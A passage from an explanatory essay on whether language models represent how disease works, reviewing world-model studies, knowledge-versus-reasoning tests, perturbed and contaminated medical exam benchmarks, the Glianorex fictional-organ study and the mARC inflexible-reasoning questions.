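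The results also come from models that are small or old compared with the leading ones of late 2026, so a failure to find good medical reasoning in them is weak evidence about what newer models do. The results leave some of the philosophical objections unanswered. Searle would say that a preeclampsia feature is one more symbol for the program to manipulate, and no experiment of this kind could prove him wrong.

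## Do models represent how disease works or only which facts go together?

The preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be part of a world model of the disease, or only links in a chain of associations. A world model is an internal structure that mirrors how part of the world is arranged and changes, and that the system uses to predict it. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) uses a common definition, in which a world model tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. In a world model of how the body regulates potassium, the objects would include the kidneys and the adrenal glands, a state might be a low level of aldosterone, and one rule would be that the kidneys excrete less potassium when aldosterone falls.

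Someone who has only learned which facts go together can still make many correct predictions about patients, but those predictions become unreliable when somebody changes a patient's treatment.

### Why patients on oxygen die more often

Hospital patients who get oxygen die more often than those who don't. Oxygen isn't what kills them, although too much of it can do harm. Doctors give it mostly to people who are already very ill. The table shows how this could look for 1,000 patients with pneumonia, with invented figures:

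| Patients | Got oxygen | Of these, died | No oxygen | Of these, died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill (200) | 180 | 54 (30%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mildly ill (800) | 100 | 2 (2%) | 700 | 14 (2%) |
| All (1,000) | 280 | 56 (20%) | 720 | 24 (3.3%) |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three abilities that are easy to confuse. The least demanding is predicting which facts go together. For example, patients on oxygen have a 20% chance of dying and other patients have a 3.3% chance, so a nurse who knows only that a new patient is on oxygen can predict a higher risk of death.

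Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder. Pearl writes do(oxygen) for a situation in which someone gives every patient oxygen, whatever their condition. If severity is the only thing that affects both who gets oxygen and who dies, the death rates would be

P(death | do(oxygen)) = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 7.6%

P(death | do(no oxygen)) = 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 11.6%

So giving oxygen to everyone, compared with giving it to no one, would prevent 40 deaths per thousand patients. The numbers don't show that severity came first and influenced the decision to give oxygen, but the calculation depends on it. If the rows had instead grouped patients by how well they were breathing an hour after the decision, the numbers could be the same, but the calculation would be wrong because the oxygen would have moved some patients from one row to the other.

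The hardest ability is saying what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a severely ill woman who got oxygen and survived would have died without it. Of every 100 patients like her, 70 survive with oxygen and 50 without. If oxygen never kills anyone who would have lived without it, then 20 of the 70 survivors, or 29%, would have died without it. But the death rates would be the same if oxygen saved all 50 who would have died and killed 30 of the 50 who would have lived. Then 50 of the 70 survivors, or 71%, would have died without it. Even a perfect trial that only counted deaths would give the same result in both cases. We judge the second case very unlikely because we know what oxygen does in the body.

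### Learning causes from books

A network trained only on hospital records would learn that patients given oxygen die more often, and this would help it predict the records. It could not reliably predict from this correlation alone what would happen if the hospital turned the oxygen off.

Textbooks are different because their writers already know about causes. Some of them, or the people they learned from, ran trials that assigned treatments at random, and others worked out the physiology in the laboratory. They then wrote that low blood oxygen damages organs and that doctors give oxygen to prevent this. A reader can learn the causal fact from that sentence without giving or withholding oxygen, and next-token prediction doesn't prevent a model from doing the same.

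But a sentence about oxygen only gives the answer for oxygen. Patients who see a hospital chaplain presumably die more often too, as do those whose families visit from abroad. A reader who has only memorised the oxygen case may miss the similarity that a reader who understood it would see. So the important question is whether a language model can apply the causal facts it has read to cases that nobody has explained to it.

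### A network that kept track of the board

Games are a good place to look for world models because researchers know exactly what the correct model is. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the Othello network mentioned earlier, a small GPT-type model, on lists of moves such as "E3" and "D3", without giving it the board or the rules. In Othello, two players put black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

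After the network was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues then trained the network again without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its top-ranked move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain the result.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, but a slightly more complex kind was wrong only 1.7% of the time. On an untrained network, that second kind was wrong about 26% of the time. They also changed the internal activity until the probe's output showed one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so it was using this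 information to choose its moves.

A complex probe can work out some of the board layout itself, so its success left doubt about whether the network represents the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues reduced that doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and that linear probes using those labels read the board almost perfectly. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the test with seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found the board layout in all of them.

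Beckmann and Queloz point out that even this network seems to use its board less in the last few moves of a game, when simpler rules may be enough, and that some of its neurons just track how far the game has gone. Othello also has only 64 squares and no hidden information, while a patient's body has far more parts, most of which doctors can't see.

### Good predictions from a bad map

Choosing legal moves is a weaker test of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns and may choose any column that isn't full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time without using any information about the board.

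They therefore proposed tests of longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, it should allow each continuation only after a sequence that makes it possible. A medical version could describe the same patient in two orders and check that the predictions match, then add that the patient's adrenal glands have been removed and check that the predictions change.

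Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks predicted a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. A standard probe also suggested that they represented the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' predictions, it looked little like Manhattan. It included streets that ran in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers forced detours, performance broke down.

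By the same tests, the Othello network trained on random games had recovered the true structure of the game, while a version trained on championship games had not. Experts avoid bad moves, so their games leave out many positions. This could matter for medicine because records contain few examples of treatments that doctors expect to do harm. But the network trained on random games also had nearly 180 times as many games to learn from, which may instead explain why it did better.

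Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, moved from streets to planets. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The researchers trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted them accurately, including in solar systems that weren't in its training data. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Its predicted forces followed a nonsensical formula, which changed depending on which solar systems the data came from. A network that had learned Newton's law should have needed only a few examples to predict the forces correctly.

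They also measured what networks carry over to new tasks in general. They trained a network on many small, made-up tasks in which the right answer depended only on the true state, and calculated two scores:

respect for state = P(same answer | same state)

distinction of states = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

A network that always gives the same answer scores 1 on respect for state and 0 on distinction, so a network has to do well on both. On Othello, the networks tended not to distinguish between different boards that allowed the same next moves. A medical network with the same tendency would not distinguish between two diseases that called for the same next test.

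*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the orbit network failed to learn gravity, a failure that persisted in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens. Its subtitle points to inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a network prefer some patterns to others. If these biases are the cause, more data of the same kind may not be enough, but changing the network or its training could help.

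These were small networks trained on one narrow kind of data. A large language model's training text also includes Newton's law and material about oxygen. The results show that accurate predictions are poor evidence that a model represents how gravity or disease works, but they don't show that large language models lack such a representation.

### LeCun and Ng on world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made world models central to his plan for better AI in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In a passage that Gupta and Pruthi quote, he writes that machine-learning systems need a very large number of trials to become reliable, and still fall far short of people at real tasks such as driving. People and many animals learn much faster, and he suggests this may be because they can learn "internal models of how the world works."

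LeCun was writing about machine learning in general, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Del Ser and colleagues (2025), also quoted by Gupta and Pruthi, make the charge more bluntly against today's large models, writing that they "rely solely on statistical associations in their training data." Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, had drawn the opposite conclusion in 2023. He took the Othello work as compelling evidence that language models build world models, and said they therefore understand the world "to some extent".

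The Othello results refute the word "solely", at least as a claim about everything that trains by predicting sequences, but they don't answer LeCun's point about speed. Someone playing Othello nonstop, at 20 minutes a game, would need about 760 years to get through 20 million games, and most people learn the rules in a few minutes. In medicine, a doctor may remember a strange drug reaction for life after seeing it in one patient, while a network may need many examples during training to learn it. These comparisons slightly overstate how quickly people learn, because someone who learns Othello in minutes has usually had the rules explained, and the doctor has years of earlier learning to fit the reaction into. A trained language model can also use a description of a new reaction immediately if the prompt includes it. LeCun's argument is therefore a good reason to expect models to have trouble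 with diseases that are rare in the training data, but it doesn't show that they fail to represent how common ones work.

### Knowing the facts and failing the task

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas directly tested whether models use the medical facts they have in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (August 2025). A model read a short passage in the style of a trial report or patient record, followed by a statement. It had to say whether the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). In one example, 8 of 20 wounds had healed two weeks after treatment with silver sulfadiazine cream, and the statement was that the cream speeds up healing. That doesn't follow, because there was no comparison group to show whether the wounds might have healed just as fast without the cream.

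For each item, the researchers also wrote true-or-false checks of the fact or principle it required. The check for the wounds was whether the result fails to prove that the cream works, given that there is no comparison group. The six models were OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. Each of the four kinds of task had ten items, and each model answered every item ten times under each of two prompts. Averaging the team's results for the individual models gives:

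| What the task asks | Reasoning tasks | Fact checks |
|---|---|---|
| Did the treatment cause the result? | 46% | 93% |
| Do the drug, dose and patient fit together? | 5% | 96% |
| Does the evidence support the diagnosis? | 24% | 93% |
| Which danger is greatest, given severity and frequency? | 9% | 86% |

Jullien and colleagues report that models averaged 25% on the reasoning tasks and 91.8% on the checks, although the reasoning scores they give for individual models average about 21%. They conclude that the models have the facts but lack the structured internal representations needed to combine them.

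Some of the failures are hard to excuse. One passage described a woman with a fever, pain in her side, pain when urinating and *E. coli* in her urine, whose doctor blamed a pulled muscle. In one answer, a model wrote that the objective evidence made a urinary infection a reasonable diagnosis, but then accepted the doctor's explanation. In another passage, 20 of 70 patients had pain where the needle went in and 3 had heart attacks, and one answer listed the pain as the greatest risk because its percentage was highest. When a check gave models the right principle, they almost always agreed with it.

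Guessing among three labels would give 33%, so a score of 5% means that the models consistently chose something other than the answer in the key. The key may be part of the reason. In one example, a patient with severe kidney disease takes a dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, that is dangerous for her. The statement says that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys, and the key marks this as a contradiction. But Jullien and colleagues define a contradiction as a statement that can't be true if the passage is true, and a dangerous drug can still lower blood sugar, so "neutral" is at least defensible. Their template for the causal tasks gives "contradiction" as the answer, but they treat "neutral" as correct when they discuss the wounds.

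The prompts didn't explain the three labels. They also asked only how the statement relates to the passage, whereas the prompts for the checks told the models to use established medical knowledge. The checks also spelled out the reasoning, so the models only had to recognise it. On the questions about danger, the small Llama model scored 25% to 27% and o3 scored 0%. That would be very strange if the questions measured reasoning, but it makes sense if o3 consistently read the labels differently from the answer key and Llama answered more at random. Jullien and colleagues note that models gave the same answer to the same item 87% of the time on average. They take this as a sign of systematic shortcuts, but systematically misunderstanding the labels would produce the same consistency.

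Failing the tasks also doesn't prove that a model lacks an internal structure, and the researchers didn't look inside any of the models. Many students can say that correlation isn't causation and still mistake one for the other, though they have some mental picture of cause and effect. Models can likewise give a wrong answer while a probe finds the right one in their internal states. The study is decent evidence that these models, from 2024 and 2025, didn't reliably apply principles they could recognise. It is weak evidence about why they didn't, or about the much stronger models of late 2026. A repeat on newer models would be more informative if it defined the labels and asked for medical knowledge in both halves of the test.

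### Concepts, states and principles

Beckmann and Queloz think asking whether a model understands is too crude, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding that researchers can look for inside a model.

Understanding a concept means connecting the different forms it appears in. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. A medical equivalent would be a feature for scurvy that responds to the word, to "vitamin C deficiency" and to a sailor with bleeding gums. The preeclampsia features come close, since they were active even though the case didn't contain the word "preeclampsia".

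Understanding the state of the world means connecting concepts into facts. Some facts stay the same, for example that ACE inhibitors can raise potassium. Others change, and the Othello network is the main example of a model that tracks such changes. The medical equivalent would be following a patient through a hospital stay. If the patient's potassium was 6.1 in the morning and 4.8 after treatment, the model should use 4.8 when reasoning about the patient that evening, even though both numbers are still in the notes.

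Understanding a principle means having one rule that covers many facts. The example here is a tiny network that learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 = 13 because the count starts again after 112. Like the other networks that showed grokking, it first memorised its examples and then found a general method. It treats each number as an angle and combines the angles with a rule from trigonometry, where w = 2π/113:

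cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. It does this at five frequencies, and only the correct answer scores highly at all of them. Researchers confirmed this method by switching off the parts of the network that carry it out. In medicine, the equivalent would be a single mechanism for potassium balance that gives the right answer for spironolactone, for furosemide and for the patient without adrenal glands. Finding one would be much stronger evidence of understanding than finding a separate fact about each case.

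However, Beckmann and Queloz also describe models as a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms working at the same time. To add 36 and 59, a Claude model combined a rough estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation that the last digit is 5. In studies of logical arguments, researchers found a mechanism that handled the logic correctly, but others that responded to how believable the content was could override it. Similarly, a model might have both a sound mechanism for the role of aldosterone and a crude rule that ACE inhibitors raise potassium. Both would give the same answer for most patients, so a high score would not reveal which one produced the answers. They would give different answers for the patient without adrenal glands, and the model might follow the crude rule.

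### Dominoes that test for prime numbers

Gupta and Pruthi doubt that even a perfect world model would amount to human-level understanding. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input and pushes the first one. The domino that falls only if the machine finds a divisor stays standing. A world model that tracks every domino can trace this to the neighbouring dominoes, which didn't fall because their own neighbours didn't, but the explanation people want is that 641 is prime.

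They make a similar point about mathematics and physics. Many mathematicians can check every step of Don Zagier's one-sentence proof about prime numbers but struggle to understand it, because they can't see why anyone would take those steps. Someone who can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom has missed the point of the model if they don't know that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

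A healthy person's blood potassium barely changes after a large meal because the body regulates it. Tracking potassium ions through the gut, cells and kidneys could also explain this, but regulation is the more useful explanation. A doctor who knows that the body regulates potassium will ask what has gone wrong with the regulation when the level is high.

One reply is to include "641 is prime" or "the body is regulating potassium" among the states that the world model tracks. Gupta and Pruthi object that this makes the idea impossible to refute, because anyone could rescue it by adding whatever state is missing. Their objection would hold if people added the states afterwards, but researchers can name an abstract state in advance, look for it inside a model and suppress it to see what changes, as Anthropic's researchers did with preeclampsia. If they found nothing, the claim that the model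 tracks that state would be wrong. Gupta and Pruthi don't deny that AI could come to understand things. Their examples are best read as a warning that finding a model's record of a patient's state doesn't show that the model understands what explains that state.

### Using a map and making one

Wu (2026) argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that even if a model had a complete and accurate picture of every known disease, including abstract explanations, this wouldn't show whether it could work out a new one. Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both can find routes that the mapmaker never thought of. Each then receives reports covering all 15 possible connections between six places in another area. One system draws a new map, while the other keeps using the old one. No question about the original area, however hard, could have revealed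 this difference.

Wu also distinguishes between learning a rule from a description and finding it from examples. A model that reads a new treatment guideline and applies it correctly has learned something, but it hasn't shown that it could have worked out the guideline from patients' results. Choosing which observations to make and remembering the results later are two further abilities. On this view, the Othello experiments support the claim that the network represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, but they don't show that the trained network could work out the rules of another game.

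A map user's knowledge can still count as understanding. Most doctors learned how the kidney works from people who had already found out, and they can apply that knowledge to patients no one has described. They would pass Grimm's test of being able to anticipate how changing one thing would change others, and a model that could do this should also be credited with understanding.

There is some evidence that systems built around language models can also find rules themselves. The main test of this that Beckmann and Queloz discuss is ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In one approach, a model helps generate candidate programs, and the system checks them against the examples and runs one that fits on the new case. Wu counts success as evidence that the whole system can get a rule from examples, though not necessarily that the model could do it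 alone. But every example in an ARC puzzle follows the hidden rule, while the first patients with a new disease don't show how it works so clearly. Some of them get oxygen because they are dying, and a system that reads their notes has to work out whether the oxygen or the decline came first.

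## Do high exam scores show medical reasoning or recognition of familiar questions?

A language model can answer an exam question by remembering a nearly identical one instead of working through the case. Students who cram can do this too, but models have more opportunity because the standard collections of questions are public. The best known, MedQA, has 12,723 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, and anyone can download them with the answers. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, distinguish the conclusion a system reaches from how it reaches it, and complain that remarkably few studies of medical models examine how the models reach their conclusions.

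### What a perturbation test can show

Perturbation tests take questions that a model usually answers correctly and change them in a way meant to leave the medical problem the same, such as reordering the options. If the model has only learned to associate certain words with a certain answer, the change should lower its accuracy.

A fall in the score is evidence of this only if the change really is harmless. The changed question must still have exactly one right answer, and it mustn't be harder for someone who knows the subject. The obvious way to check is to have doctors answer both versions. Suppose that a model falls from 90% to 70% and doctors fall from 88% to 76%, to take invented numbers. Then the part of the drop that is peculiar to the model is

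(90 − 70) − (88 − 76) = 8 points

The other 12 points suggest only that the question got harder.

In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) assume that a reliable physician reaches the same conclusion when the information looks slightly different. They didn't test any physicians, but the assumption is safe for their mildest changes, such as replacing the labels A to D with Roman numerals. They also removed the labels, moved the right answer to position D, and told models to pick the three wrong options instead of the right one. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B usually lost less than four points and never more than ten. MedGemma-4B, a small model with medical training, lost 24 points when it had to pick the wrong options. Superficial changes of format can therefore still lower small models' scores considerably, though they now have little effect on large models.

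### An organ that does not exist

Researchers can also rule out memory by asking about something that nobody could have read about. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, used an imaginary organ called the Glianorex. A physician wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote four-option questions from their own textbooks, 488 in all. The researchers tested models without showing them either textbook, so a test-taker with only real medical knowledge would have had to guess and should have scored about 25%. The models averaged 64%. Two physicians who tried 100 of the questions scored 27% each.

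The models behind that average were GPT-4o and older or smaller ones. None of them can have been trained on the anatomy of the Glianorex, so they must have reached the answers some other way. To find out how, Griot and colleagues tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 70.1%, and still scored 46.5% when they removed the questions and left only the answer options. The options alone therefore accounted for 21.5 of the 45.1 points by which it beat guessing, and the other 23.6 depended on the question.

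DeepSeek-V3's written reasoning gave some hints about how it did this. It favoured very specific options, and its stated reason was that specific answers are often correct in exams. It picked one option for looking the most "constructed". It carried over facts from real autoimmune diseases and sometimes made up facts about the organ. The options it chose were not significantly longer than the others, so length wasn't the cue.

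The study's main weakness is that language models wrote the material. When a model writes a question from a textbook passage, the right option comes from the passage, but the model has to invent three wrong ones. The right option may fit the wording of the question a little better, or sound more like something a language model would write. Another language model might detect these differences even if a doctor wouldn't. Using two models to write the material guards against patterns specific to one of them, but not against patterns they share.

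Griot and colleagues think such biases are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the physicians did so badly. But the low scores show only that the physicians didn't notice any cues. If the cues are detectable mainly by language models, we would expect a gap like this. A set of Glianorex questions written by people would be a much better test.

The study shows that models can score 64% on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject, but not that they answer real exam questions in the same way. Griot and colleagues point out that models with higher MedQA scores also tended to do better on the Glianorex questions, and suggest that better exam results partly reflect better pattern recognition. But stronger models may be better at most things, including making sensible guesses about an unfamiliar gland. Some of what the models did was also similar to what a good student does. A student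 who has never heard of "Glianorexiditis" can still infer from the ending that it involves inflammation, and then make a reasonable guess about treatment.

### Real exams with the question hidden

People wrote most real exam questions, so it is more worrying when models can answer them from the options alone. Cocchieri and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B only the options from standard medical exams, where guessing would score 25%. On MedQA, the three models chose the right answer 39% to 44% of the time. On the medical parts of MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge with many short factual questions, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 50%.

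The models may have remembered some of the option lists, or worked out from the options what the question probably was. They may also have used cues that exam writers leave. Models can get part of a high score on these exams without reading the case. But the same models scored about 90% on average when the questions were included, so they also got a great deal from the case.

### Taking away the right answer

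Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made a more drastic change. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether that was now the correct choice, which left 68 questions. All six models did worse on the changed versions:

| Model | Original | Changed | Drop in points |
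|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

These are the figures in the paper's table. Its running text attaches three of the drops to different models.

Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions need the same clinical reasoning, so a model that reasons should score the same on both, and a fall suggests pattern matching. But the tasks differ, because a test-taker can answer the original question by seeing that one option is better than the other three, while choosing "None of the other answers" requires being sure that all three are wrong. Many medical questions ask for the best next step, and once that step is removed, the second best can look acceptable. In the paper's printed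 example, the missing answer is "Reassurance", and a doctor who would have chosen it might settle for the most harmless of the remaining options.

Only 68 of the study's 100 changed questions passed the clinician's check, which gives some idea of how common this problem is. No doctors took the test, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the format.

Memorisation is also a poor explanation of the failures. A model that had memorised the answer to a MedQA question could choose "None" because that answer was missing. Passing this test therefore doesn't prove that a model reasoned.

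The differences between the models are more informative, because all six faced the same awkward format. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason before answering, answered 6 and 11 fewer questions correctly, while the other four answered between 18 and 26 fewer correctly. These numbers are rough because there were only 68 questions. But if the drop measures reliance on familiar patterns, training in reasoning seems to reduce that reliance a lot.

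Newer models have the same weakness, at least when they don't reason for long. When Cocchieri and colleagues made a similar change, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 90.6% to 64.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 55.2% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87.1% to 63.5%. All three models can reason at length, but the researchers limited them to low or medium effort to save money. They don't report having a clinician check that "None" was the right answer to each changed question. If about a third of the questions still had a defensible option, as in the sample that Bedi and colleagues started with, that could account for most of the drop.

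This also affects their headline result. Cocchieri and colleagues call a model reliable on a question only if it gets all seven versions right: the original, five altered ones and one without options. GPT-5-mini did this on 58.0% of questions. That figure can't be higher than the model's score on the hardest version, which was 64.1%, when "None" was the right answer. Most of the apparent unreliability therefore came from that one questionable change.

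There is also some evidence that models avoid "None" even without a medical question to answer. When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the MedQA questions and showed only the options, "None" was always correct, but GPT-5-mini picked it 3.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.8% and GPT-OSS-120B 14.5%. Random guessing would have picked it 25% of the time. Avoiding "None" is a sensible strategy because it is rarely the answer in the exams in the models' training data. A low score on the changed questions therefore partly reflects this habit.

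In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer with "None of the Above" in difficult cases from the journal *JAMA*. GPT-5.2 Chat chose that option about half the time and GPT-4o about 30% of the time. When the researchers changed the label to "I don't know" and kept the case and other options the same, GPT-5.2 Chat's rate fell to 25%. The two labels differ somewhat in meaning, since a model that prefers one of the remaining options has no reason to choose "I don't know". But the size of the effect shows how much these scores depend on wording unrelated to the patient.

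### Have the models seen the questions before?

Websites freely copy public exam questions, so these easily end up in training data. Researchers call this contamination. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested for it in September 2026 by showing models the answer options and asking them to write the missing question. A model that can reproduce a particular clinical case from four options has probably seen it, although it may also guess the topic when the options are distinctive. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna rebuilt about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest of the twelve models compared rebuilt 9.3%. Another language model judged whether the rebuilt questions matched the originals.

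The models scored 7.4 points higher on average on questions they could rebuild. This gives a rough idea of how much familiarity adds to a strong model's overall score:

0.25 × 7.4 ≈ 1.9 points

The true figure could be lower, because easy questions may be easier both to answer and to rebuild, or higher, because a model may remember the answer to a question it can't rebuild. But each model correctly answered between 56% and 71% of the questions without being able to rebuild them. When only the larger of two models from the same company got a question right, it was less likely than usual to be able to rebuild that question. So the larger models' higher scores don't seem to come from having memorised more.

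In the same study, Nananukul and Kejriwal also withheld the options and asked the models to answer in their own words. The average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, had the largest drops. The researchers conclude that models can pass medical exams when they see the options but struggle without them.

In *ReMedQA*, however, removing the options lowered the three large models' scores by only four or five points. The two studies tested different models, but their marking methods probably explain much of the contrast. Cocchieri and colleagues reworded the end of each question so that it made sense without options, and dropped questions that couldn't be reworded. They then matched each answer to the closest original option and had a second model recheck answers that matched none. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept the original questions and required the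 same answer as the key. A doctor who wrote "check kidney function" where the key had "measure serum creatinine" might pass under one method and fail under the other. How much models depend on the options is therefore still unclear, and marking a few hundred doctors' answers both ways would help a lot.

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to write new questions. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had six leading models of late 2025 write a 300-question exam, and found no copies or near-copies of the questions among more than 200,000 public items. The six models still scored between 85.7% (Kimi K2 Thinking) and 91.7% (Claude Opus 4.5). Physicians answered 90 of the questions and got 85.6% right. At least half of the models correctly answered 94.4% of the same 90 questions, but the difference between this figure and the physicians' score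 could be due to chance.

This makes it very unlikely that the models got their high scores by remembering particular questions. But the design favours them, because the same six models wrote the questions, voted on which ones were valid and then took the exam. They would have voted out a sound question that most of them misunderstood. They averaged 98.3% on the 79 questions that all six gave the top rating for accuracy.

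Language models also wrote the Glianorex questions, but physicians could only guess at the answers to those. Physicians did well on the new exam, so it must test medicine that doctors know. They flagged 17 of the 90 questions as possibly wrong or illogical, but another physician reviewed those 17 and upheld the original answer to each.

A reworded question still poses the same medical problem. A model that has read thousands of descriptions of appendicitis can recognise another one, just as a surgeon can. To test whether a model can also reason, researchers need questions where recognising a familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer.

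### Questions where the familiar answer is wrong

*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC, a set of 100 questions of this kind. Sticking with a familiar solution when it no longer fits is known in psychology as the Einstellung effect. One question describes a lethargic man who takes warfarin and aspirin, which both make bleeding more likely. In an ordinary patient, a doctor would worry about bleeding in the brain. But this man has an invented condition called "Nobrain syndrome" and has no brain, so he can't have that kind of bleed. The right answer is to find out more about his history, but GPT-4o chose plasma and vitamin K to reverse the effect of the warfarin.

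Another patient has lived on a space station all his life, has low blood pressure by Earth's standards and appears to be asleep. GPT-4o chose a drug that raises blood pressure, when the right answer was to try waking him up. In a third case, OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring a child's blood pressure again with a cuff on his forehead, and incorrectly wrote that special cuffs exist for this.

Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored 50% and 48%. The physicians answered the same questions, so the questions' strangeness can't fully explain the models' lower scores. But 66% is not very high for questions that other physicians had judged reasonable for a new medical graduate. Some answers are also correct only because the alternatives are absurd. In the third case, a child has dangerously low blood pressure, and the answer marked correct is maintenance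 fluids, a slow drip that covers ordinary daily needs. A doctor would normally give fluid much faster, but that wasn't an option.

Members of the same group repeated the test less than a year later. In *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%. The scores of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' scores. Models without training in reasoning still did poorly.

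The team also looked at the 20 questions that most of the physicians had got wrong. The five best models consistently answered 55% to 70% of these correctly, while the physicians averaged 36%. This comparison favors the models, because choosing questions that most physicians missed guarantees the physicians a low score. The questions had also been public since early 2025, so some of the newer models may have trained on them.

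The change is large even with these reservations. Kim and colleagues had suggested that the rigidity might come from the design of neural networks and the way developers train them. The newer models are still neural networks that began by predicting text, so neither can have been a fixed barrier. They also had more training in reasoning, and the researchers ran them at the highest effort.

Not every test of this kind shows such a recovery. *MedEinst* (2026), which looks for the same effect in differential diagnosis, reports that GPT-5 still gave the typical diagnosis very often when the evidence favoured another. It concludes that greater capability alone doesn't make models robust and that they need a separate step for checking the evidence, which the researchers' own system has. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which isn't about medicine, reports that nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude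 Opus 4.6, responded to how a problem looks instead of what it requires. None of them used extended reasoning in that experiment. Together with the mARC results, this suggests that whether a model reasons before it answers can matter more than how new it is.

### Asking for the steps

But telling a model to think step by step can lower its scores on clinical text. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks that used real clinical text in nine languages, and 82 of the models did worse when the prompt asked for the steps. Stronger models lost the least, with Gemini 2.5 Flash dropping 1.6 points, DeepSeek-R1 2.1 and GPT-4o 3.5. In the four models that the researchers examined more closely, scores fell further below those for direct answers to the same items as the written reasoning got longer.

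This is weak evidence that the written steps contribute nothing to the answers, because many of the tasks need little reasoning, such as picking out details from a note or assigning standard codes. A clerk probably wouldn't assign codes any better by writing a paragraph before each one. Wu and colleagues also scored summaries and free-text answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer, which is a crude measure of quality. And the experiment doesn't compare every model with and without reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1's developers trained it to reason before it answers, whatever the prompt says.

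Asking models to show their steps has mixed effects on exam questions. Guo and colleagues found that it helped 12 of 17 models on MedQA but only 7 of 17 on the harder *JAMA* cases. It lowered GPT-5.2 Chat's MedQA score by 11.5 points.

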